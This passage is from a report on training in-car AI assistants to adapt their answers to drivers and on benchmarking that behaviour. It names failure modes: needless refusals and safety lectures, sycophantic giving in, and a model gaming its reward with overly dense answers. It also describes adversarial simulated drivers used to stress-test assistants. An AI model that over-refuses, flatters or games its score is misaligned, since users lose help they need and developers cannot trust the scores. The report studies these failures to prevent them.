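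The examples should also contain only information that the assistant will have when people use it. When Wu and colleagues used a model to rewrite their instruction files, the model could see what the right action had been, but it had to judge each decision by the information the assistant had at the time. If a car app will detect only that the car is moving, training answers shouldn't depend on the driver being about to merge.

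Fine-tuning needs no long prompt and no extra checking time. Its main weakness is that the developer has to retrain the assistant whenever the policy changes. Trained behaviour can also appear where it isn't wanted. For example, the assistant may give short answers to users at a desk.

### A score that doesn't reward silence

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same request, and each gets a score. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This can teach a model to handle requests for which nobody has written a perfect answer, but the model learns whatever the score rewards. If the score rewards only brevity, the refusal in the table scores higher than the good answer for the driver, because the refusal has 14 words and the good answer has 29.

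A better score starts with usefulness. This one is a proposal, with illustrative numbers:

score = 10 × (required points covered / required points) − (words over the limit / 8) − 3 if the answer lectures

Eight words take about three seconds to speak. Answers are limited to 50 words for a driver and 200 for a parked user. The driver's answer has two required points: the choice between a refund and a flight, and the warning about the refund. The parked user's answer has four: those two, meals and a hotel, and compensation.

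| Answer | Words | Score when driving | Score when parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 82 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 |
| Short answer | 29 | 10 | 5 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 14 | −3 | −3 |

The full explanation beats the refusal even for a driver, as it should.

A common training method compares each answer's score with the average for the group. For these three answers to a driver, the average is 4.3, so the short answer gets +5.7, the long one +1.7 and the refusal −7.3. At first, training would therefore make the long answer slightly more likely too. Once the model has stopped refusing, the average of the remaining two scores is 8, and the long answer gets −2. A developer who stops training too early could get an assistant that never refuses drivers but talks to them for too long.

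An LLM judge, a language model that grades answers, can check which required points an answer covers. Code should count the words, because it counts exactly. Training should penalise false statements more than omissions, or the assistant may guess to fill a gap.

A model might exploit even a sensible score by squeezing every required point into one sentence that reads well but is too dense to follow by ear. The developer should have people listen to a sample of answers, preferably while they do something else, and correct the scoring if the listeners miss the point.

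### What goes wrong, and examples that help

No one seems to have published a study of training an assistant on a driving policy, so these failures are predictions based on how such training works and on problems with existing assistants.

| Failure | Likely cause | Examples to add |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers to parked users | Too many of the examples involve drivers | As many parked users as drivers, and ordinary chats with no context field |
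| Refusing passengers | The model treats any car as a driver | Passengers who ask for photos or long documents on their own phones |
| Forgetting the context | Most examples are short | The same request on turn 2 and turn 30, with the car parking or setting off in between |
| Giving in to "I'm fine" | Training rewards agreement | Pairs in which the driver insists on something harmless and on something dangerous |
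| Lecturing about safety | Reminders look responsible to whoever grades them | Good answers to drivers that never mention driving |

Chats without a context field matter most, because most users of a general-purpose model aren't in a car. The data should also include chats with people who mention cars but aren't driving, such as someone at home who asks why their engine won't start. Otherwise the model may learn to be brief whenever a message contains the word "car".

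The app can also repeat the context field on each turn so that the model keeps using it. Long training conversations are still necessary, because the model has to adjust its answers when the field changes. If the driver parks on turn 12, the answer on turn 13 should be as full as it would be at home.

It is difficult to train an assistant to respond when a driver says "I'm fine", because the right response depends on the request. A driver who insists on hearing everything about a cancelled flight should hear it, but one who wants to watch a match on the screen should get the radio commentary instead. The training examples need to include both kinds of response, because an assistant that only sees examples of holding firm will become stubborn about harmless requests, while one that only sees examples of giving way will fail to protect drivers who argue.

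To discourage lecturing, the score should penalise a safety reminder only when the driver could do nothing useful with it, as with "Please focus on the road". Penalising every mention of safety would also discourage the assistant from telling a driver with blurred vision to stop somewhere safe and get help.

Whatever the mix of training data, the developer should leave out some topics and some ways of revealing that the user is driving. For example, if the training data reveals driving only through context fields, testers can check how the model responds when a user at home says that their partner is listening on the motorway.

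## Testing whether the behaviour holds

After training an assistant to treat drivers differently, a developer still needs to test whether it does so reliably and whether drivers are any better off. Cheap tests can mostly show whether the behaviour is reliable, but measuring the effect on drivers requires people behind a wheel. The table lists the tests from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
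|---|---|---|
| Single written requests | Whether an answer follows the policy | Behaviour late in a long conversation |
| Simulated conversations | Whether the assistant keeps to the policy as things change | How a person hears and uses the answers |
| People in a simulator | Mental load, reactions to hazards, what people remember | What people do on their own trips |
| People on real roads | Load in real traffic | Rare events such as crashes |
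| Monitoring after release | Rare events, and drivers who work round the assistant | Causes, unless the developer compares versions at random |

Text tests take far fewer resources than simulator studies with drivers. In one benchmark, a run of 100 simulated conversations cost about $11, while NHTSA expects to screen 1,330 people to get usable simulator data from 144. Developers should therefore repeat the text tests whenever the model or its prompt changes, and use driver studies only for questions that text tests can't answer.

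### Written requests with known right answers

Afroze and colleagues wrote 202 scenarios for vehicle commands. Each specifies the command, who is speaking, what the car is doing and which functions are available, and the model picks one of the seven responses described earlier. For example, the model should set the temperature when the driver of a parked car asks, but at highway speed it should leave the driver to turn off lane assist by hand. Similar commands need different responses in different situations, so this benchmark comes closer to a matched pair than the others below.

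| Model | Right decision | Carried out a command wrongly | Refused a command wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 3.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 13.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 1.9% | 0% |

The smallest model looks safer than the next one up if we count only the commands each wrongly carried out, but that is partly because it refused 17 of the 41 commands it should have carried out. Any test of a driving policy therefore needs to count wrong refusals as well.

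The researchers determined the correct decisions themselves, without independent annotators. The model also only names a decision without writing the reply, so the test would not detect a model that correctly chooses to refuse but then lectures the driver for a minute.

*DriveSafe*, an older benchmark by Kumar and colleagues, is mainly of historical interest because it tested models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. It has one unsafe request for each of 129 risks and measures how often a model refuses or steers the user to something safer. The rate ranged from 0 to 86 percent, depending on the model and the type of risk. The benchmark has no harmless requests, so an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score.

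A third kind of text test checks what an answer leaves out, which matters if the assistant shortens its answers. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) describes a contest between four programs that searched for questions that an assistant would answer without a relevant safety warning from the car's manual. In one example, a driver asks how to turn on adaptive cruise control in bad weather, and the answer ignores the weather. The assistant omitted a warning in 57 percent of its answers to the most efficient program's questions.

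Another program phrased its questions to get brief answers. It found the most omissions, 898, but the fewest per question, so the contest doesn't show that brevity makes an assistant drop warnings. A developer could test this by running the same questions with the driving policy on and off.

### Why CAR-bench counts three successes out of three

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests whether an assistant can handle a whole conversation. The assistant has 58 tools, such as window controls and email, and must follow 19 policies, one of which requires it to check the weather before opening the sunroof. A second language model plays the driver. Code checks whether the assistant follows 12 of the policies, and a language model judges the other 7.

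There are 240 tasks:

- 100 ordinary ones
- 90 in which the researchers have removed a tool or some information, so the assistant has to admit that it can't do what the driver wants
- 50 ambiguous ones, which the assistant should settle from the state of the car or the driver's preferences if it can, and by asking if it can't

In CAR-bench's ambiguous tasks, an unnecessary question counts as a failure. So does a wrong action that the assistant later corrects, because a window that opens unexpectedly could distract the driver. These two rules are the closest the benchmark comes to measuring the driver's attention.

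The assistant tries every task three times, and the main score is the share it gets right all three times. A driver makes similar requests again and again, so an assistant that checks the weather on Monday but forgets on Tuesday isn't dependable. GPT-5 solved 68 percent of the ambiguous tasks at least once but only 36 percent all three times. Most of its failures came from acting or asking the driver before looking up what it needed.

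If a test requires three successes in a row, an assistant that succeeds on 90 percent of tries will pass only 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), assuming each try is independent. To pass 90 percent of the time, it needs to succeed on about 96.5 percent of tries.

Real tries aren't independent, because some tasks are harder than others. GPT-5 got 46 percent of the ambiguous tasks right on a single try and 36 percent right on all three tries. If the tasks had all been equally hard, the second figure would have been only about 10 percent, so its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. Testers should therefore look at which requests fail as well as how many. A request that always fails probably needs a new rule or new training examples, while one that fails occasionally may only need code that applies an existing rule every time.

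Newer models have improved only modestly by themselves. Averaged over the three kinds of task, GPT-5 got 54 percent right on all three tries. Wu and colleagues report 59.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 62.8 percent for GLM-5.2. On the ambiguous tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 39.3 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 48.2 percent.

When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 their library of instruction files, its average on the public tasks rose to 94.5 percent, but they had refined the files on those tasks. On the 30 hidden tasks, the method scored 70 percent, even with the newer GPT-5.6-Sol. The tasks and models differ, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the files were tailored to the public tasks. The gap is still a good reason to hide some test requests from everyone who writes prompts or training examples.

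The simulated driver makes mistakes too. Kirmayr and colleagues inspected GPT-5's failures over five tries at each task and found errors by the simulated driver in 41 of 1,200 conversations (3.4 percent). Those errors alone kept GPT-5 from a perfect record on 18 of the 240 tasks (7.5 percent). The test's own faults matter more when the consistency rule is stricter, so people should read a sample of failures before attributing them to the assistant.

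### Simulated drivers who look for trouble

CAR-bench's simulated drivers follow a script. The ones in Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, a study from September, try to make the assistant fail. The researchers tested a carmaker's prototype with six different language models behind it. Each conversation worked like this:

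1. The simulated driver made a request, such as a route with a charging stop and dinner before 8 pm.
2. After each answer, an LLM judge labelled any failures, such as a forgotten condition or an unjustified refusal.
3. The software chose one of five tactics for the next request: changing the subject and coming back, being ambiguous, piling up conditions, asking for something dangerous or distracting, or demanding several stops in too little time.
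4. Once a tactic had exposed the failure it was designed to find, the software dropped it and tried another.
5. After 8 or 10 turns at most, the judge scored the whole conversation.

Conversations failed 19.2 percent of the time with ordinary simulated drivers and 82.7 percent of the time with adversarial ones. Safety violations appeared in 2.5 percent of the ordinary conversations and 26.7 percent of the adversarial ones.

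Neither set of figures estimates how often real drivers run into trouble. Much of the increase came from the adversarial drivers' harder requests, with poor planning appearing in 62.3 percent of their conversations and 0.6 percent of the others. The method is useful for finding faults to fix and for comparing two versions of an assistant under the same pressure.

It also found faults later in the conversation. With ordinary simulated drivers, about three quarters of the failures came in the early turns, while adversarial simulated drivers exposed failures throughout. A test that ends after two questions can't detect an assistant that stops adapting its responses to driving on turn eight.

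Requests for something dangerous or distracting were meant to reveal too little caution, but they mostly led to unjustified refusals rather than safety violations.

The overall score averages five equal parts: following instructions, handling context, planning, safety, and the share of the driver's goals that the assistant achieved. A conversation passes at 0.75, so an assistant with full marks for everything else and zero for safety scores 0.8 and passes. A test of a driving policy should make any serious safety failure an automatic fail.

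### How far to trust an LLM judge

Negi and colleagues collected 8,550 conversations, too many for people to read, so their result depends on the model used as a judge. To check the judge, they had 12 people score 37 conversations and compared those scores with the scores from six candidate models.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. GPT-5 mini, the model they chose as the judge, averaged 0.68 with the human raters, about the same as the 0.65 the humans averaged with one another. Four of the six candidates did worse, at 0.57 to 0.60, so a developer can't assume that any capable model will be good enough.

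This result applies only to the qualities the judge scored, which did not include brevity or how easy an answer is to follow by ear. The whole test also used text, and a sentence that is clear on the page can be very hard to follow while driving.

A developer who wants a judge to assess answers for drivers should test the judge again on that task. Several people could listen to 50 answers while doing something else, then state each answer's main point. If the judge approves answers that the listeners couldn't follow, it needs better criteria. If the listeners disagree, the criteria are probably too vague for people or models to apply.

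### What these scores leave out

None of these five tests measures whether an assistant's answers become better suited to a driver. An assistant could do very well in all of them and still answer a driver's question about a blood test with 180 words and a chart. CAR-bench scores actions and rule-following, while Negi and colleagues score instructions, context, planning and safety. The vehicle-command benchmark scores a choice between seven labels, *DriveSafe* scores refusals, and the DeepTest contest tests for missing warnings.

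The *LoCar* benchmark, which rejects troubleshooting lists of three or more items, comes closer, but that limit can't show whether the assistant goes back to full answers once the car is parked.

### A matched-pair test

The test proposed here gives the assistant the same request twice, once from a user who is parked and once from a user who is driving. For example, the user might say, "My partner's just rung to say the dog has eaten some grapes. Is that dangerous?"

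A good answer for a driver is "It can be. Grapes can damage a dog's kidneys, so your partner should ring a vet now, even if the dog seems fine." This takes about nine seconds to say. The answer for a parked user should add that the vet will want to know the dog's weight, how many grapes it ate and when, and that nobody should try to make the dog sick unless the vet advises it.

The test would work like this:

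1. Write 100 requests that nobody has used in a prompt or in training, and that cover every part of the driving policy.
2. Before seeing any answers, list the points that the driver's answer and the parked user's answer must each contain.
3. Send each request in a fresh conversation, changing only the context field. Do this three times for each version, which makes 600 answers.
4. Have code count the words and check for anything on the screen. Have an LLM judge mark the required points without seeing the context field, so that its own idea of what drivers should hear doesn't affect the marks.
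5. Pass the pair only if both answers pass.

The last step matters most. The table shows how four simple assistants would score on requests that need different answers.

| Assistant | Driver's answer | Parked user's answer | Score if marked separately | Score in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the full answer | Fails | Passes | 50% | 0% |
| Always gives the short answer | Passes | Fails | 50% | 0% |
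| Refuses drivers, helps everyone else | Fails | Passes | 50% | 0% |
| Adapts to the context | Passes | Passes | 100% | 100% |

Marked separately, three useless policies look half right. Marked in pairs, they get nothing.

About 20 of the 100 requests should need the same answer whether or not the user is driving, such as "Turn the heating down" or "What time does the chemist close?" Otherwise, an assistant could do well by changing everything it says to drivers. Another 20 or so should signal driving with a kind of cue that the developer left out of the training data, such as the remark about a partner on the motorway. If the assistant passes when the context field signals driving but fails when only the remark does, it has learned to respond to the field without learning much about drivers.

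After that, the developer can run the pairs inside longer conversations. They could adapt Negi and colleagues' adversarial driver for this by having it also insist "I'm fine, tell me everything" and park or set off halfway through.

### Checking for too much restriction

The matched pairs catch an assistant that refuses drivers or shortchanges parked users. Other users need tests of their own.

| Situation | Sign of too much restriction |
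|---|---|
| An ordinary chat with no context field | Shorter answers or more refusals than before the developer added the policy |
| A passenger with their own phone | The assistant won't show photos or a long document |
| Someone at home whose car won't start | A clipped answer, or advice to watch the road |
| A driver who says "go on anyway" about a harmless subject | The assistant refuses or asks again |
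| A driver with an urgent problem | The assistant offers to deal with it later |

For ordinary chats, the best comparison is with the same model before the change. People can read pairs of answers, one from each version, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the old version much more than half the time, the driving policy has made the assistant worse for people who aren't driving.

The developer should report failures to adapt and needless restrictions as separate rates. In a single average, a drop in one could hide an increase in the other, just as the smallest Llama model's low rate of wrongly executed commands hid its refusals.

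To compare two versions of the assistant, the developer should test both on the same requests. Afroze and colleagues did this with McNemar's test, which uses only the requests that one version passes and the other fails. Suppose the new version passes 18 requests that the old one fails, and fails 6 that the old one passes. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. A split of 10 to 6 could easily be due to chance.

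### How many trials are enough

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a model is reliable. GPT-4o and both Gemini models recognised all 16 emergencies in the vehicle-command benchmark, but a model that misses 17 percent of emergencies would still have about a 5 percent chance of recognising all 16.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a rate of 1 percent and 300 trials, that is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. So if an assistant gets through 300 trials without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 1 percent. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this 95 percent upper limit.

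| Result | Highest likely failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| No failures in 16 trials | 17% |
| No failures in 300 trials | 1% |
| One failure in 300 trials | 1.6% |
| No failures in 3,000 trials | 0.1% |

The trials have to be different requests. Asking 100 questions three times each gives 300 answers, but much less information than asking 300 different questions, because the same questions tend to fail each time. The requests also have to resemble what drivers say, or the bound on the failure rate applies only to the test requests.

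Whether a 1 percent failure rate is good enough depends on the failure. If drivers have 100,000 conversations a day, that rate means 1,000 failures a day. That may be tolerable if the assistant gives a 60-word answer when the limit is 50, but not if it brushes off someone who mentions suicide. The part of the policy that covers suicide therefore needs thousands of varied tests, and people who work on crisis lines should read many of the answers.

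### NHTSA's planned voice study

Text tests can't show what an answer does to someone's driving. A study that could help with this is at the planning stage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection* (2026) describes a simulator experiment with 144 drivers aged 18 to 70, divided equally between six voice systems. Three are Android Auto, CarPlay and Google built-in, and the other three are carmakers' own. After a practice drive, each person would do eight drives of about four minutes:

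- three tasks by voice, such as finding a nearby grocery store and adding a stop for petrol
- the same three tasks on the touchscreen
- one task by voice that many of the other systems can't do, such as sending an email
- a final drive in which a hidden obstruction suddenly comes into view while the driver is doing a task by voice or by touch

The researchers would record lane position, speed, glances, pupil size, heart rate and performance on the detection response task (DRT). The obstruction would come last because people may drive differently after it.

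The surprise hazard is probably the most valuable part, because it tests how well people react in the middle of a voice task, which the crash recordings can't establish. But each driver faces it only once, either talking or tapping, depending on chance. An even split would put 72 drivers in each group, which may be enough to compare voice with touch. There would be only about 12 voice users for each system, too few to rank the systems.

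The study still needed approval at its last published stage. NHTSA announced in a second notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Distraction*, that it would submit the plan to the Office of Management and Budget. The agency had received four comments on the first notice. The second notice mentions improvements to the study but doesn't describe them.

One of the four comments came from Consumer Reports, which supports the study but wants three changes. The most important is adding a drive with no extra task. Without one, NHTSA could find that talking is better than tapping but not how much worse either is than just driving. NHTSA's earlier research used such a baseline, along with an n-back memory task as a reference point. The baseline is worth adding, since it would take only one more four-minute drive.

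Consumer Reports also wants drivers to rate how demanding each task felt. This would reveal tasks that feel easy but take a lot of attention, as conversations seemed to in the Gemini Live road test.

The third criticism is that testing only familiar systems makes the conditions too favourable. Drivers would also have to complete each task three times in training before the measured drive. NHTSA plans to record errors during this training. Consumer Reports argues that repeating, correcting or abandoning a failed request may distract drivers, so the test should include failed requests. This is harder to fix than the missing baseline, because errors happen unpredictably and make drivers difficult to compare. One solution would be to give every driver the same recognition error in one of the drives.

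### What a study of answer style would add

Even with those changes, NHTSA's study would compare systems with one another and voice with touch. It wouldn't test the central assumption of a driving policy, which is that drivers are better off with a 14-second answer than a 72-second one.

Researchers could test this safely in a driving simulator by having each driver ask the same assistant several questions of similar difficulty. The assistant would give its usual full answer, a short one, or a short one with an offer to save the rest, in random order. In a fourth version, it would refuse to answer, and researchers would leave a phone within reach to see whether drivers pick it up.

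The researchers should count missed DRT buzzes over a fixed period, such as the two minutes after the question. The count would reflect both the time a short answer saves and any follow-up questions, which could cancel out the benefit.

The Gemini Live miss rates, 43 percent in conversation and 29 percent otherwise, give a rough idea of the effect to expect. With 30 buzzes in two minutes:

- with the 72-second answer, the driver misses about 18 × 0.43 + 12 × 0.29 = 11.2
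- with the 14-second answer, the driver misses about 3.5 × 0.43 + 26.5 × 0.29 = 9.2

The difference is 2 buzzes in 30, or about 7 percentage points. How many drivers the study needs depends on how much this difference varies from person to person. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level:

number of drivers = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences / average difference)²

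If the standard deviation is 15 points, which is a guess, the study needs 7.85 × (15 / 7)², or about 36 drivers. If follow-up questions halve the benefit, the study needs four times as many, about 144, which is the size of NHTSA's whole study. A pilot with about ten drivers would give a better estimate of the standard deviation.

Counting missed buzzes isn't enough, so the study should also include a surprise hazard and ask drivers afterwards what the assistant told them. A style that leaves drivers with more attention but the wrong idea about their blood test isn't a success. Each driver can be properly surprised only once, so the hazard comparison would need many more people than the DRT comparison.

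### On the road and after release

A road test should come only after simulator tests have shown that the new style doesn't slow people's reactions to hazards. In earlier road tests, the AAA Foundation (2017) combined video, GPS data and the DRT with a workload questionnaire after each condition, and varied the order of the conditions between drivers. The same methods would suit a comparison of answer styles. But researchers shouldn't exclude trials in which a driver misses a turn, although the Gemini Live test allowed such exclusions.

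Some effects are too rare to detect in any experiment of this size. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver brakes hard during or just after one conversation in 1,000, and that short answers would cut that by a fifth. Detecting the difference would take about 350,000 conversations with each style, which is more than any simulator study could collect, but a popular assistant could collect them in days. The developer would give short answers to a random half of users and count hard braking over the same fixed period for both groups. Without random assignment, the difference might only reflect that people ask longer questions on quieter roads.

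Most of the useful signals are less dramatic than braking, and the car or phone can count them without storing what anyone said:

- how often drivers interrupt an answer or tell the assistant to stop
- how often they ask a follow-up question within half a minute
- how often they return to a postponed subject after parking
- how often they handle the phone within a minute of a refusal or a postponed answer
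- how often they turn the driving policy off

Each count can be misleading on its own. Fewer follow-up questions could mean that the short answers are good, or that drivers have given up on the assistant. If drivers also handle their phones more after the assistant postpones an answer, it is probably postponing too much, even if it passes every text test.
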